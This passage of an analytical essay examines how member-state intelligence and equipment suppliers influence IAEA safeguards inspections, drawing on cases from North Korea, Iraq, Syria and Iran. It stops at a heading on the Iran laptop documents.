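Pakistan chose which parts to send, and the IAEA could not be sure they were representative. This casts more doubt on a mismatch than on a match. If the particles had not matched, Iran could have replied that Pakistan had picked the wrong machines. A match is much harder to arrange, since Pakistan would have needed parts carrying the same mixture of isotopes that inspectors had already found in Iran.

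The United States was the largest supplier of the inspectors' tools, and its officials had treated the particles as a sign of a weapons programme. American scientists helped to examine the evidence, and the agency reported that it mostly favoured Iran. The United States would be unlikely to have chosen this finding if it could dictate laboratory results, so the case is some evidence against capture. However, the case concerns physical traces that several countries could measure, and a supplier's word counts least for evidence of this kind.

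### Where a supplier could bias a result

To falsify a swipe result, a laboratory would have to guess which country the coded sample came from, avoid altering a hidden control sample, and avoid being contradicted by another laboratory with a duplicate. Regular comparisons between laboratories also make it risky for a laboratory to consistently bias its results. For example, the Central Analytical Laboratory, the Czech member of the network, reports that it ranked second for accuracy among 26 laboratories in one French-run exercise.

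Splitting samples between laboratories exposes false results more reliably for some materials than for others. Laboratories that receive portions of the same uniform powder should get the same answer, so a false result stands out. Two swipes of the same bench, however, may carry different particles. If one laboratory finds three highly enriched particles and another finds none, both may be honest, so a laboratory that left out an inconvenient particle would run little risk of being caught. To settle the question, inspectors would have to return for more samples, which is possible only if the state still admits them and has not demolished the building.

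No case seems to have become public in which a member state's laboratory falsified an IAEA sample, or a supplier rigged an IAEA instrument to change a finding. This is somewhat reassuring, because Iran, Syria and others had strong incentives to expose such a case during decades of disputes. It is less reassuring about omissions, because nobody complains about a particle that a laboratory left out of its report.

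### Which tools get built

Member states can influence which tools exist without deceiving anyone. The department's recent list of new equipment includes a robot that checks spent fuel in storage ponds, tested with Swedish and Finnish support, and a laser system that guards stored fuel, installed at a plant in Finland and tested in Germany. Finland and Sweden both plan to bury their spent fuel, and inspectors will need ways to verify it. These are sensible projects, and the agency wants them. But countries with large civil nuclear industries tend to develop tools for the facilities they have, which are declared, so these tools are of little help with a secret plant.

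Long lead times make early choices hard to correct. The system for checking uranium cylinders took about 15 years to go from proposal to prototype, and the IAEA still listed the transfer of such a system among its developments for the year to June 2025.

When the agency seeks help with methods, it can spread the influence more widely. To estimate how long a state would need to build a bomb by a given route, its analysts use a model of an undeclared plant, with standard times for processing the material. Experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including the United States, Russia and Brazil, helped to define the model, which makes it harder to dismiss as an American product. Its credibility matters because the shorter and more sensitive routes receive more inspection.

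Wide-area sampling could have reduced the agency's need for tips from governments, because it involves looking for traces across regions of hundreds of thousands of square kilometres instead of at a chosen site. Several support programmes finished a study of it in 1999. They assumed a secret plant producing 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Kuhn and colleagues report that air sampling looked the most promising, but that a network could be expensive even under the best conditions. The Additional Protocol allows wide-area sampling only after the Board approves the procedures, and it has not become a routine measure. Cost and physics are enough to explain this, without assuming that any donor had a hidden motive. Without wide-area sampling, inspectors can still find very small traces of secret work by swiping surfaces, but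 only after somebody has told them which building to enter.

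## How member-state intelligence enters an inspection

Inspectors often learn from a government which building to enter. The IAEA calls such tips third-party information, meaning anything that a state, an organisation or an individual volunteers about another state. Some of it concerns trade, such as an order for nuclear equipment that an exporter refused to fill. The more sensitive part is information collected through what the agency calls "national means", which covers spies, listening posts and military satellites.

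### The Statute and the Board's decisions

The IAEA's Statute contains no rule written for intelligence. The closest provision is Article VIII, on the exchange of information, which says each member "should" provide whatever it judges helpful. The same article uses the binding "shall" for scientific results that members obtain with the agency's help. So a government that knows of a secret enrichment plant in another country can keep quiet without breaching the Statute. Article VIII also requires the agency to make the information it receives available in an accessible form, which suits research papers, but no intelligence service would share a secret on those terms. Article VII protects secrets by forbidding staff to disclose confidential information they learn in their work.

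After the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme, Hans Blix, then Director General, wanted clearer authority for the IAEA to use outside information. *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020), written by two Russian diplomats in Vienna in a personal capacity, describes the debate. On 5 December 1991 Blix told the Board that outside information about which Iraqi sites to inspect had been decisive, and that an agency relying only on what Baghdad told it would have become a "paper tiger". He proposed that the agency accept information from any source, including national intelligence services, and that two specialists reporting directly to him analyse it and advise him whether to use it. Blix conceded that governments might have ulterior motives for sharing information, but he thought ignoring it would be a bigger mistake than trusting it unconditionally.

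Western governments backed him. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, feared that the IAEA would become a kind of Interpol, working from intelligence services' files and intruding on states' sovereignty. The Soviet delegation agreed that inspectors needed new tools but foresaw serious political and technical problems in using them.

In a February 1992 compromise, the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to obtain additional information and visit additional locations, and confirmed that inspectors must check whether a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. Checking completeness means looking for what a state has left out, so inspectors now had a clear reason to follow leads. But the Board did not take up Blix's call for all members to share what they knew about violations elsewhere. By May 1993 he was telling governors that the Secretariat had begun to collect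 and analyse all the safeguards information that members gave it.

The Secretariat told the Board in 1991 that it used information from national means, according to its timeline in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The timeline does not record a vote to approve the practice, but governments gradually accepted it anyway. In 2005 the General Conference invited states to report refused nuclear exports, and in 2010 the parties to the NPT called on any state with concerns about another's compliance to share them with the agency. Maslov and Ustinov criticise how the agency handles such information but acknowledge that nobody now directly disputes its right to analyse it.

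### From an offer to a report

If an intelligence service comes to believe that a warehouse in another country holds undeclared centrifuges, its government first decides whether and when to tell the IAEA. It might prefer to keep watching, to confront the other state privately, or to wait until disclosure would have more effect. In 2009 Western states announced that Iran had secretly built an enrichment plant at Fordo, a discovery their intelligence services had kept to themselves for some time. Iran had written to the agency about the plant shortly before the announcement, reportedly because it had learned that Western intelligence had found it.

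A government that decides to share intelligence must then decide how much detail to reveal. An original photograph would show how sharp its cameras are, and a full transcript might identify the person who passed it on. Hibbs, a specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *Intel Inside* (2012) that governments therefore degrade their evidence before handing it over, which makes it harder to authenticate. Inspectors then have to judge a blurred picture without being able to question its source.

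The agency tries to reassure suppliers by protecting the information it receives. The Board approved a confidentiality regime in December 1997. Staff may see a file only if their duties require it. The safeguards department runs its own computer network, separate from the rest of the agency, and keeps classified papers in safes inside secure offices. Its staff sign an undertaking to protect confidential information, even after they leave.

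A state evaluation group, a team of specialists led by the officer responsible for the accused country, then examines the tip. According to the Secretariat's 2014 paper, staff assess a published scientific article by considering whether the source is reputable, whether the technical details make sense, and whether the work is relevant to safeguards. They drop articles that are not relevant. Staff presumably try to assess tips the same way, but they often cannot judge the reputation of a source that the supplier has hidden from them.

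If the tip seems plausible, the group compares it with everything else the agency holds on the country. For the warehouse, analysts could buy commercial satellite images, for which the agency had contracts with about 20 suppliers in 2014. They might look for unusual security or a roof too warm for snow to settle. They could also look for centrifuge parts in the reports of refused purchases, of which the agency received about 150 a year, and compare the country's declarations with those of its trading partners. Some tips fail at this stage. The Secretariat told members in 2014 that it had found some third-party information to be accurate and some to lack credibility, but did not say how much of each.

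These comparisons are most useful where the agency already knows a great deal. In a country with little declared nuclear material and no Additional Protocol, inspectors have few records and few findings of their own. They must rely more on other states' export reports and on open sources, and they have less evidence that could expose a false tip.

If the group still has questions, the agency always takes them to the accused state first, and the Secretariat reports that this usually settles the matter. The supplier must then decide whether the accused state may see the evidence. Showing a document could help that state's security service find the leak. But a government cannot easily rebut a document it has not seen, and it can cite the secrecy as a reason not to answer. Iran and the agency argued for years over Iran's access to the laptop documents, papers on alleged Iranian weapons research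 that the United States obtained in 2004.

Whether inspectors can then enter the warehouse depends mainly on which agreements the state has signed. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, the agency can request a special inspection. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that it rarely does so because, in practice, governments expect it to have credible evidence of a violation first. Under an Additional Protocol, the agency can ask to take environmental samples at any location in the country. A state that cannot grant access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the request in another way, for instance at adjacent locations. If swipes from the warehouse carried particles of enriched uranium, the agency would have its own evidence and would no longer need to rely on the word of the state that supplied the intelligence.

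The evaluation group puts its conclusions in a report, which the responsible director and a departmental committee review before the Director General reports to the Board. The state that supplied the intelligence has no formal part in these steps, but it can put pressure on the people involved. In late 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme leaked a graph from an alleged Iranian weapons document to the Associated Press, to strengthen the case for halting the programme. Hibbs believes that the agency had probably already seen the document and that its staff had debated whether it was genuine.

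The Director General has to take responsibility for contested judgements. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei concluded that intelligence about a revived Iraqi nuclear programme was not genuine. His successor, Yukiya Amano, judged intelligence on Iran to be authentic and published his findings in 2011. American officials had promoted both sets of claims, so ElBaradei's decision is evidence that a powerful supplier cannot count on the agency to accept its intelligence. A supplier has much more control over which cases the agency opens, and when.

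### Why inspectors need tips

Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that national intelligence agencies and international inspectorates have complementary strengths. Intelligence agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of a hidden programme. Inspectors are seen as legitimate, so they can go on site and confirm or disprove an allegation. Acton accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both sides, but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements and wants it to become more common.

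Baker, who studied nuclear verification for lessons that might apply to AI treaties, finds that tips from intelligence agencies "appear to be irreplaceable" for identifying possible undeclared sites. Baker first cites expert opinion. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, for example, wrote that the wider access under the Additional Protocol tends to work only if intelligence services or whistleblowers supply leads. Baker found no expert who took the opposite view.

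Baker identifies four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. Intelligence tips were the main or only reason the agency began to look in the last three, and none of the four investigations began mainly through the agency's own routine processes. Iraq was unusual because the Security Council had given inspectors special powers after a war. But according to Blix, outside information was decisive there too, so Baker's count of three may be too low.

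The Iranian case is less clear than the count suggests. Wasil and colleagues, like many others, trace the first lead to an Iranian opposition group. Some analysts argue that American intelligence had already alerted the agency, and Baker finds their argument persuasive. If they are right, the inspectors depended on a government even for a lead that seemed to come from private citizens.

Baker's third argument is that intelligence agencies have an obvious advantage because they can recruit spies, intercept communications and take sharper pictures than those sold commercially. The IAEA has never described a process for finding undeclared sites that is as thorough as its checks at declared ones.

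Four states are a small sample, and nearly all the evidence from them dates from periods when they had no Additional Protocol to help inspectors. Commercial satellite images have improved since then, and the agency can sometimes find discrepancies without a tip. In 2005, for example, it told the Board that it had used open sources to assess whether a state's declaration was correct and complete. Member-state intelligence is probably irreplaceable for finding a carefully hidden plant, but less so for detecting experiments that leave a trail in journals or trade records. Counting the sites that tips uncovered also leaves out the tips that sent inspectors to the wrong place.

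Member states also depend on the inspectorate. Baker suggests that a state that already knows about a secret plant may still need the IAEA, because other governments distrust intelligence agencies for their hidden methods and national loyalties. An accusation is more credible once inspectors have checked it. States that supply intelligence therefore have a reason to want an inspectorate that sometimes rejects their claims, since one that accepted everything would soon lose its credibility.

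### Better protection and more sharing

A government that knows of a violation may stay silent because speaking up would reveal how it knows. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that an international organisation can solve this problem if it can analyse and act on secret information without circulating it widely. This contradicts the common view that such bodies help mainly by making information public.

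To test the argument, Carnegie and Carson assembled new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and analysed all known proliferation cases. They conclude that when the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. In a 2017 draft under the same title, they described the second result as a fall in "nuclear-related transgressions". The published wording is rightly more cautious, because a suspected facility may be legitimate and an illicit one may be too well hidden to arouse suspicion.

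The first result is easy to believe, because people share more with someone who can keep a secret. It may be understated, since better protection should also make disclosures harder for researchers to see. The second is harder to attribute to intelligence, because the Board approved the confidentiality regime in the same year as the Additional Protocol, and inspectors had begun environmental sampling only the year before. A state considering cheating in 1998 therefore had more to fear from inspectors as well as from informants. Baker also lists only seven non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT that pursued nuclear weapons, so a decision by one or two governments could noticeably change the trend.

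Carnegie and Carson warn that this solution gives informed states "a subtle form of influence" and conflicts with the ideal of transparency. Secrecy encourages a government to share what it knows about a rival, but it also prevents other members from noticing what that government has held back about a friend. Carnegie and Carson also argue, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, that states which enforce the nuclear rules publicise violations selectively, because publicity can make cheating look common and make the cheat seem more threatening to other states. A government may therefore have reasons to keep quiet other than protecting its sources.

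### Russia and "intelligence-driven" safeguards

Russia has pressed this concern most persistently. Disagreement over the state-level concept became heated in 2012, according to *Lexical History of the State-level Concept* (2021), a study by the Vienna research centre VCDNP. The agency had called its growing use of outside sources "information-driven safeguards", but Russian diplomats called it "intelligence-driven". Iran's ambassador adopted the Russian phrase in late 2012, when he accused Western countries of seeking unrestricted access to developing countries' national security affairs.

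Russia's reasons were partly political. *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (Hibbs 2014) recounts that in July 2012 President Vladimir Putin told Russian ambassadors to defend the national interest more vigorously, citing Libya, Syria and Iran. Russian diplomats also knew that many of the senior staff guiding safeguards reform had come from laboratories and agencies linked to the US government. But Hibbs reminded his Moscow audience that Russia had supplied information too. In the early 1990s it told the agency about South Africa's weapons work, and in 2002 it provided information that supported the agency's doubts about American claims on Iraq. The Iraq case shows the value of having suppliers who disagree, because Russia could help the agency test an American allegation.

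Other governments shared some of the concern. Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013), a post on a legal blog critical of the concept, reports that many states objected to including it in that year's safeguards resolution. The Secretariat gave its first detailed answer in the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), where it promised that its conclusions would be independent and based on its own findings. It listed six factors that could change how it treats a particular state, such as the state's nuclear facilities and its cooperation with inspectors, and ruled out political considerations.

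When members asked for more, the Secretariat held six technical meetings and issued its longer paper in August 2014. The paper described to members, for the first time, how the Secretariat handled third-party information. It stressed that this was a very small part of what the Secretariat received, compared with about 700,000 entries a year in states' nuclear accounting reports. The comparison does not fully answer the objection, because one tip about a warehouse can open an investigation that hundreds of thousands of accounting entries never would.

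Maslov and Ustinov argue that third-party information lay behind almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance, listing Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. This claim is too broad, because the governments of Romania and Libya disclosed their own violations. It is reasonable for the other four cases, though, and it agrees with Baker's count. Baker concludes from those cases that inspectors need intelligence, but Maslov and Ustinov conclude that inspectors rely on it too much.

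Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, defended the concept as the next logical step and complained that some governments were using the debate to question measures in place since the early 1990s. She later worked with Russian and other specialists, including Hibbs and Kuchinov, on a joint paper in *IAEA Safeguards*. They accepted that the agency had internal procedures to prevent bias, but found that neither of the agency's papers explained in detail how the evaluation groups apply them.

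In 2015 the General Conference called for the agency to develop its approach to each state in consultation with that state and in strict accordance with existing agreements. Russia was not satisfied, and in 2025 its delegate, Mikhail Kondratenkov, was still asking for a comprehensive report that the Board could approve (*Statement by the Representative of the Russian Federation Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). At the NPT review conference in 2026, he said the state-level approaches were "merely an experiment" until the Board received such a report (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*).

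He also told the conference that the agency may base its conclusions only on information whose credibility the Secretariat is prepared to defend in open debate. Maslov and Ustinov had described a broader version of this test in 2020 that also applied when the agency plans inspections. Western governments rejected it as micromanagement. An American official had earlier accused Russia of trying to undermine the agency's ability to evaluate all the information available to it.

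If the Secretariat had to defend every tip publicly before using it to plan a visit, suppliers would have to expose their sources or stay silent, and Carnegie and Carson's findings suggest that many would stay silent. If the test applied only to conclusions, it would come close to the Secretariat's promise to rely on its own findings. NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), written by Russian and American specialists, takes much the same position, holding that inspectors may use intelligence to plan their work but must base their conclusions on their own activities.

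The test is hardest to apply when a state refuses access and the agency has no samples, only a document that its supplier will not let it share. Under the Russian rule, the Secretariat could not rely on that document, so a state could avoid a finding by keeping inspectors out. The Board could still refer the state to the Security Council, since it does not need proof of diversion to do so. It would be acting on the refusal, which every member can see, and would not have to decide whether the document was genuine.

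## Iraq, North Korea and Syria: intelligence that helped, misled or came late

In April 1993, the Board of Governors acted on North Korea's refusal to give inspectors access to two sites at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre. American satellite photographs had helped the IAEA identify the sites, but its suspicion that North Korea was hiding something came from samples.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

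North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and in May the country gave the agency a list of its nuclear material. The list included a small quantity of plutonium, which North Korea said it had extracted in 1990 in a single round of reprocessing, the chemical treatment that separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the reprocessing.

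The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends mainly on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Reprocessing always leaves some plutonium in the waste, so the isotope mix in the separated plutonium and in the waste from a single round should match each other and the fuel's history. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), none of the three matched. Hans Blix, then Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that do not fit. The waste implied that North Korea had separated other, undeclared plutonium, but the agency could not tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

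Inspectors hoped to settle the question by finding the rest of the waste. In September 1992 North Korea let agency officials briefly visit two places where they suspected some of it was stored. One had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other appeared to be a one-storey building under military control, but the agency later received information that it had a floor below ground. In January 1993 inspectors named another suspected site nearby. *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023), from the research group 38 North, identifies the two disputed places, the military building and the site named in January, as Building 500 and the Old Waste Site.

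In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, Demetrius Perricos, then an IAEA inspector, describes photographs of a waste site in North Korea. They came from intelligence agencies, because nobody yet sold pictures that sharp. The site looked like one in Iraq, and the same country had supplied both. Later pictures showed that North Korea had covered the area with earth and planted trees on it.

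North Korea refused to let inspectors visit the two sites. It argued that they were military and that the agency had used information from a third party. The agency replied that its samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. On 9 February 1993 Blix invoked the agency's right to a special inspection, and later that month the Secretariat showed the photographs to the Board. Perricos recalls that the governors had never before seen such a presentation about a member state. The Board called access to the sites "essential and urgent". North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against.

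Baker's view that intelligence prompted the search in North Korea is fair for the two sites, but the IAEA first doubted the country's declaration because of the samples in July 1992. The photographs mostly influenced where inspectors wanted to go. The Board based its verdict on North Korea's refusal of access and on measurements that did not match the country's declaration, so the verdict would have stood even if the photographs had been doctored.

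However, the measurements were less independent of the United States than they look. Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas* reports that much of the testing took place at the US Air Force Technical Applications Center, so one government supplied the photographs and also helped produce the evidence that made them relevant. North Korea could have challenged the results by letting inspectors take more samples, as the agency was asking.

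In a 1994 statement that the IAEA published, North Korea complained that the United States had masterminded the whole affair. But the agency had its own reason to press hard. Time magazine reported during the dispute that the agency wanted to avoid another embarrassment like the one in Iraq. It had also asked for explanations for about seven months before demanding a special inspection.

The finding did not get inspectors into the sites. The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea froze the plutonium plants but put off the special inspection for years. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. The agency never learned how much plutonium was missing from the 1992 declaration.

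### UNSCOM and the spying reports of 1999

In Iraq, the Security Council had put the IAEA in charge of nuclear matters and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), in charge of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM relied on governments much more than the IAEA did. Governments lent it experts, the United States flew a U-2 spy plane on its behalf, and several intelligence services passed it leads.

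Some of these leads were very good. In 1995 Israel told UNSCOM that Iraq had bought large quantities of growth medium, which laboratories use to culture bacteria. The commission checked with the exporters, whose records showed that Iraq had imported far more than its hospitals could have used. That July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents. The exporters' records made the tip easy to verify without knowing how Israel had learned of the purchases.

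Iraq also moved weapons documents and equipment to hide them from inspectors. To find out how, UNSCOM began listening to the radio traffic of the units responsible. Those units also protected Saddam Hussein, so recordings that helped inspectors find documents could also help a foreign government find him.

On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used the inspections for its own spying. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) cited American and UN sources on an operation to track Hussein's movements by eavesdropping on his security units. In March the Post published a more damaging report about eavesdropping equipment hidden in UNSCOM's camera relays in 1996. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the Post relied on unnamed government employees and documents, and its sources said UNSCOM had neither authorised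 the operation nor benefited from it.

Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, denied in January that his team had helped anyone to spy, and the United States denied misusing the mission, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). By March a White House spokesman, David Leavy, acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence, but maintained that it had done everything "to support UNSCOM in its effort to break Iraq's concealment". He would not discuss whether it had kept information from UNSCOM. The media watchdog FAIR notes that the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department also declined to repeat their categorical denials.

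Leavy's defence is reasonable for the listening that UNSCOM knew about. In a press report reproduced by Global Policy Forum, officials gave the same explanation when answering the charge that the eavesdropping was part of an effort to overthrow Hussein. They said inspectors had to penetrate the security units because those units concealed the weapons. The defence does not work for the hidden equipment, because a government trying to help inspectors would have had little reason to hide the help from them.

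The United States may not have been the only country to use inspectors as spies. In an article archived by FAS (1999), Jason Vest and Wayne Madsen allege that France and Russia, which wanted to do business with Iraq, did so too. If so, the likely cause was the practice of borrowing staff, since an expert on loan still has an employer at home who may want a report.

Inspections in Iraq had already stopped when the scandal broke. Iraq had ended its cooperation with UNSCOM in 1998, and the inspectors had left before American and British air strikes that December, weeks before the first of these reports. The reports did hurt the chances of a return. Iraq had long called UNSCOM a tool of American intelligence, and it could now cite American newspapers. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, found officials and diplomats at the UN who doubted that the inspection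 system would survive, and some who feared for the UN's other disarmament work. Butler resigned at the end of June 1999, and weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002.

American support influenced UNSCOM's methods most, because the commission could not have listened to Iraqi radio traffic without help from intelligence services. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in August 1998, accused Washington of interfering with timing as well, by pressing UNSCOM to call off surprise searches. Neither Ritter's complaint nor the newspaper reports show that a supplier changed one of UNSCOM's findings. The four questions do not cover the worst damage, which came from information that flowed out of the inspectorate. A government that uses an inspectorate as cover for spying can ruin it without changing any findings, because the inspected state then has a good reason to keep inspectors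 out.

### UNMOVIC's rules and the tips of 2002 and 2003

A UN panel that reviewed the inspections in 1999 recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The panel also stressed that monitoring should serve only the Security Council's resolutions. That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff were international civil servants and could not take instructions from governments. A share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for them.

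Hans Blix came out of retirement to lead UNMOVIC. He accepted intelligence from any government and gave none in return, an arrangement he called one-way traffic. UNSCOM, UNMOVIC's predecessor, had often traded intelligence, for example by taking U-2 film to Israel for analysis. Blix's rule risked making governments less willing to share tips, because they could no longer expect to see what inspectors had found with them. He told the Security Council in February 2003 that the amount of information was gradually increasing, though the United States was then seeking support for a war and had a strong motive to share.

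The rule could not stop governments from spying on UNMOVIC to get information it would not share. MacAskill reported in *The Guardian* in 2004 that Blix suspected someone had bugged the commission. An Australian broadcaster had quoted an intelligence official who said that agencies routinely monitored Blix's mobile phone calls from Iraq. Butler thought it "plainly silly" to imagine that nobody had listened to his own calls in earlier years.

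From late November 2002 until it withdrew in March 2003, UNMOVIC tested tips about sites by visiting them. Blix later told the BBC that inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence services had suggested, and that none of the three held weapons of mass destruction. One tip led to a private house containing documents, mainly about enriching uranium with lasers. Others led to conventional munitions or to nothing. In February 2003 CBS News quoted a source who called the American tips "garbage after garbage after garbage".

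When inspectors found nothing at a site, the tip could have been wrong, Iraq could have moved the weapons, or the United States could have been withholding its best leads. The United States did withhold some leads. The New York Times reported in 2004 that the CIA had acknowledged not giving the UN 21 of the 105 sites that it ranked as high or medium priority. But the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, with full access, found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. So most of the tips probably turned up nothing because the belief that Iraq had the weapons was wrong, and the inspectors' failure to find any had been accurate evidence about Iraq.

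### The Niger letters

In December 2002 the State Department publicly accused Iraq of trying to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA, which was again running nuclear inspections in Iraq, asked for the evidence. In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The agency did not receive the evidence until February, when it got letters and other documents about a sale supposedly agreed between Niger and Iraq.

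These papers were unusually easy to check because they contained names, dates and signatures that Niger's records could confirm or contradict. VOA reported that the agency compared their format, contents and signatures with correspondence from Niger's government and discussed the charges with both countries. Seymour Hersh wrote in *The New Yorker* that exposing them took a few hours. One letter dated October 2000 bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

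On 7 March 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic", and outside experts agreed. He also rejected another American claim, that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Warrick (2003) noted in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake* that Bush had made that claim in two major speeches. On 11 March a CIA memo, *Iraq* (2003), accepted the IAEA's conclusion about the documents. The CIA said that a foreign government had supplied them and that the United States had expressed concern about whether they were genuine when it passed them on.

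The memo is evidence against the charge that the CIA planted a forgery. It also shows that the US government told the inspectors its doubts in private, while the public heard the accusation without those doubts. Britain stood by its statement about Africa, saying it had separate intelligence, which it did not give to the IAEA because another government owned it. The IAEA could not test that intelligence, so its finding covered only the letters it had seen.

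The states that supplied intelligence clearly affected which questions the inspectors pursued and when. American accusations put Niger and the tubes at the top of the agency's list, and the agency had to wait about two months for the Niger documents, which it could discredit within hours. The agency still reached its own conclusions, which contradicted those of the United States, the largest contributor to its budget. The United States and its allies nevertheless invaded Iraq on 20 March.

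### Syria's reactor, 2007 to 2026

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. The United States had known about the site for months. In his memoir *Decision Points*, Bush recalls that a foreign intelligence partner had shown him photographs that spring and that Israel's prime minister had asked him to bomb the site. Neither government told the IAEA. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010), the agency received in April 2008 the allegation that the building had been a nuclear reactor.

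By then Syria had cleared the site, taking about seven weeks to remove equipment, demolish what remained and bury it. ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, expressed regret in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) that nobody had given the agency the information in time, and that the attack came before inspectors could find out what the building was.

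Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and said the building had been a military missile installation. The agency had to work out from images what the building had been. It measured the building on commercial satellite images taken between 2001 and 2007 and found that it resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Two member states supplied images of the ruin, which appeared to show a central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and a pond for spent fuel. The agency checked these against a radar image it had bought itself, which agreed with them as far as its resolution allowed. It was more cautious about the most vivid evidence, photographs of a reactor vessel that a member state had published, and called them "not inconsistent" with its own estimate of the dimensions.

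Inspectors could check the water pipes with less help from other governments. Syria claimed that pumps at the site sent river water to a civilian treatment plant about five kilometres away. Satellite images and the inspectors' own observations showed that the pumps had no connection to the plant before the bombing. They fed the building, and another pipe carried water from there back to the river, as a reactor's cooling system would need. After the attack, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and connected the pumps to the treatment plant.

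Inspectors' swipes also picked up particles of processed natural uranium. Syria blamed the Israeli missiles, but the agency judged this improbable from the particles' shape and distribution. In May 2011 Amano concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. According to a footnote to the finding, absolute proof is impossible in safeguards and the agency must draw reasonable inferences. The agency declined to assess three other sites that governments had linked to the reactor, because Syria had not let inspectors see them. In June the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China were among those voting against.

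Maslov and Ustinov cite Syria as a case where the agency relied mostly on third-party information, which they believe splits the Board. They are right that the allegation and the sharpest images came from governments, and the vote was far closer than the one on North Korea. But the agency itself gathered or bought the evidence on the pipes, the dimensions and the particles. It also declined to judge the other three sites, which suggests that it did not simply repeat what it was told.

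Because the two governments waited a year to share their intelligence, the agency lost the chance to ask to enter the building while it still stood. American officials explained in 2008 that they had feared an early disclosure might start a war. They could also have argued, from the experience of North Korea, that Syria would refuse inspectors and finish the reactor. That is a serious argument, because bombing a running reactor would spread radioactive material. Still, the two governments chose to forgo inspection while it could have been useful. The suppliers of the intelligence thus determined when the agency opened the case and, by waiting until the evidence had gone, which methods it could use.

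Inspectors could first test the finding thoroughly after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government gave them access, and excavation uncovered cooling pipes consistent with a nuclear reactor, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). The Arms Control Association (2025) reports that samples from one of the three other sites contained uranium particles, some of which pointed to the processing of uranium ore concentrate. The Board unanimously closed the case in September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria's Past* (2026). Iran still objected to how the agency had handled the case between 2008 and 2011. *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published by Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, argues that conclusions should not rest solely on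 third-party information, satellite imagery or uncorroborated inference. The excavation shows that the agency's inference about the reactor was sound. Read literally, Iran's rule would have allowed that inference, because the agency also had its own samples.

The pattern of 2007 may have partly repeated itself. Soon after Assad fell, Israel bombed the entrances to Site 99, a hidden Syrian store of nuclear material. Ynet's *IAEA to visit Syria after US-brokered deal to remove nuclear material* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States then discussed what to do about the material for more than a year. Syria's new rulers told the Americans that they had not known about it, and notified the IAEA in a letter of 17 July 2026. It is not publicly known whether Israel or the United States had told the agency privately before then.

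This time the inspectors had access. American officials had described the material as yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore, but in August Grossi's team broke through walls and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, about 55 tonnes of which had already been made into fuel rods.

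## The Iran laptop documents, 2004 to 2015

The laptop documents, more than a thousand pages in all, appeared to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead in the early 2000s. Most of that work consisted of drawings, calculations and letters, so the IAEA had much less physical evidence to look for than inspectors in Syria, who could eventually dig up pipes and break through walls. For ten years the agency had to judge the documents largely without such evidence. The United States, which supplied them, had a large say in which ones the agency could keep and which it could show to Iran.

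### How the files reached Vienna

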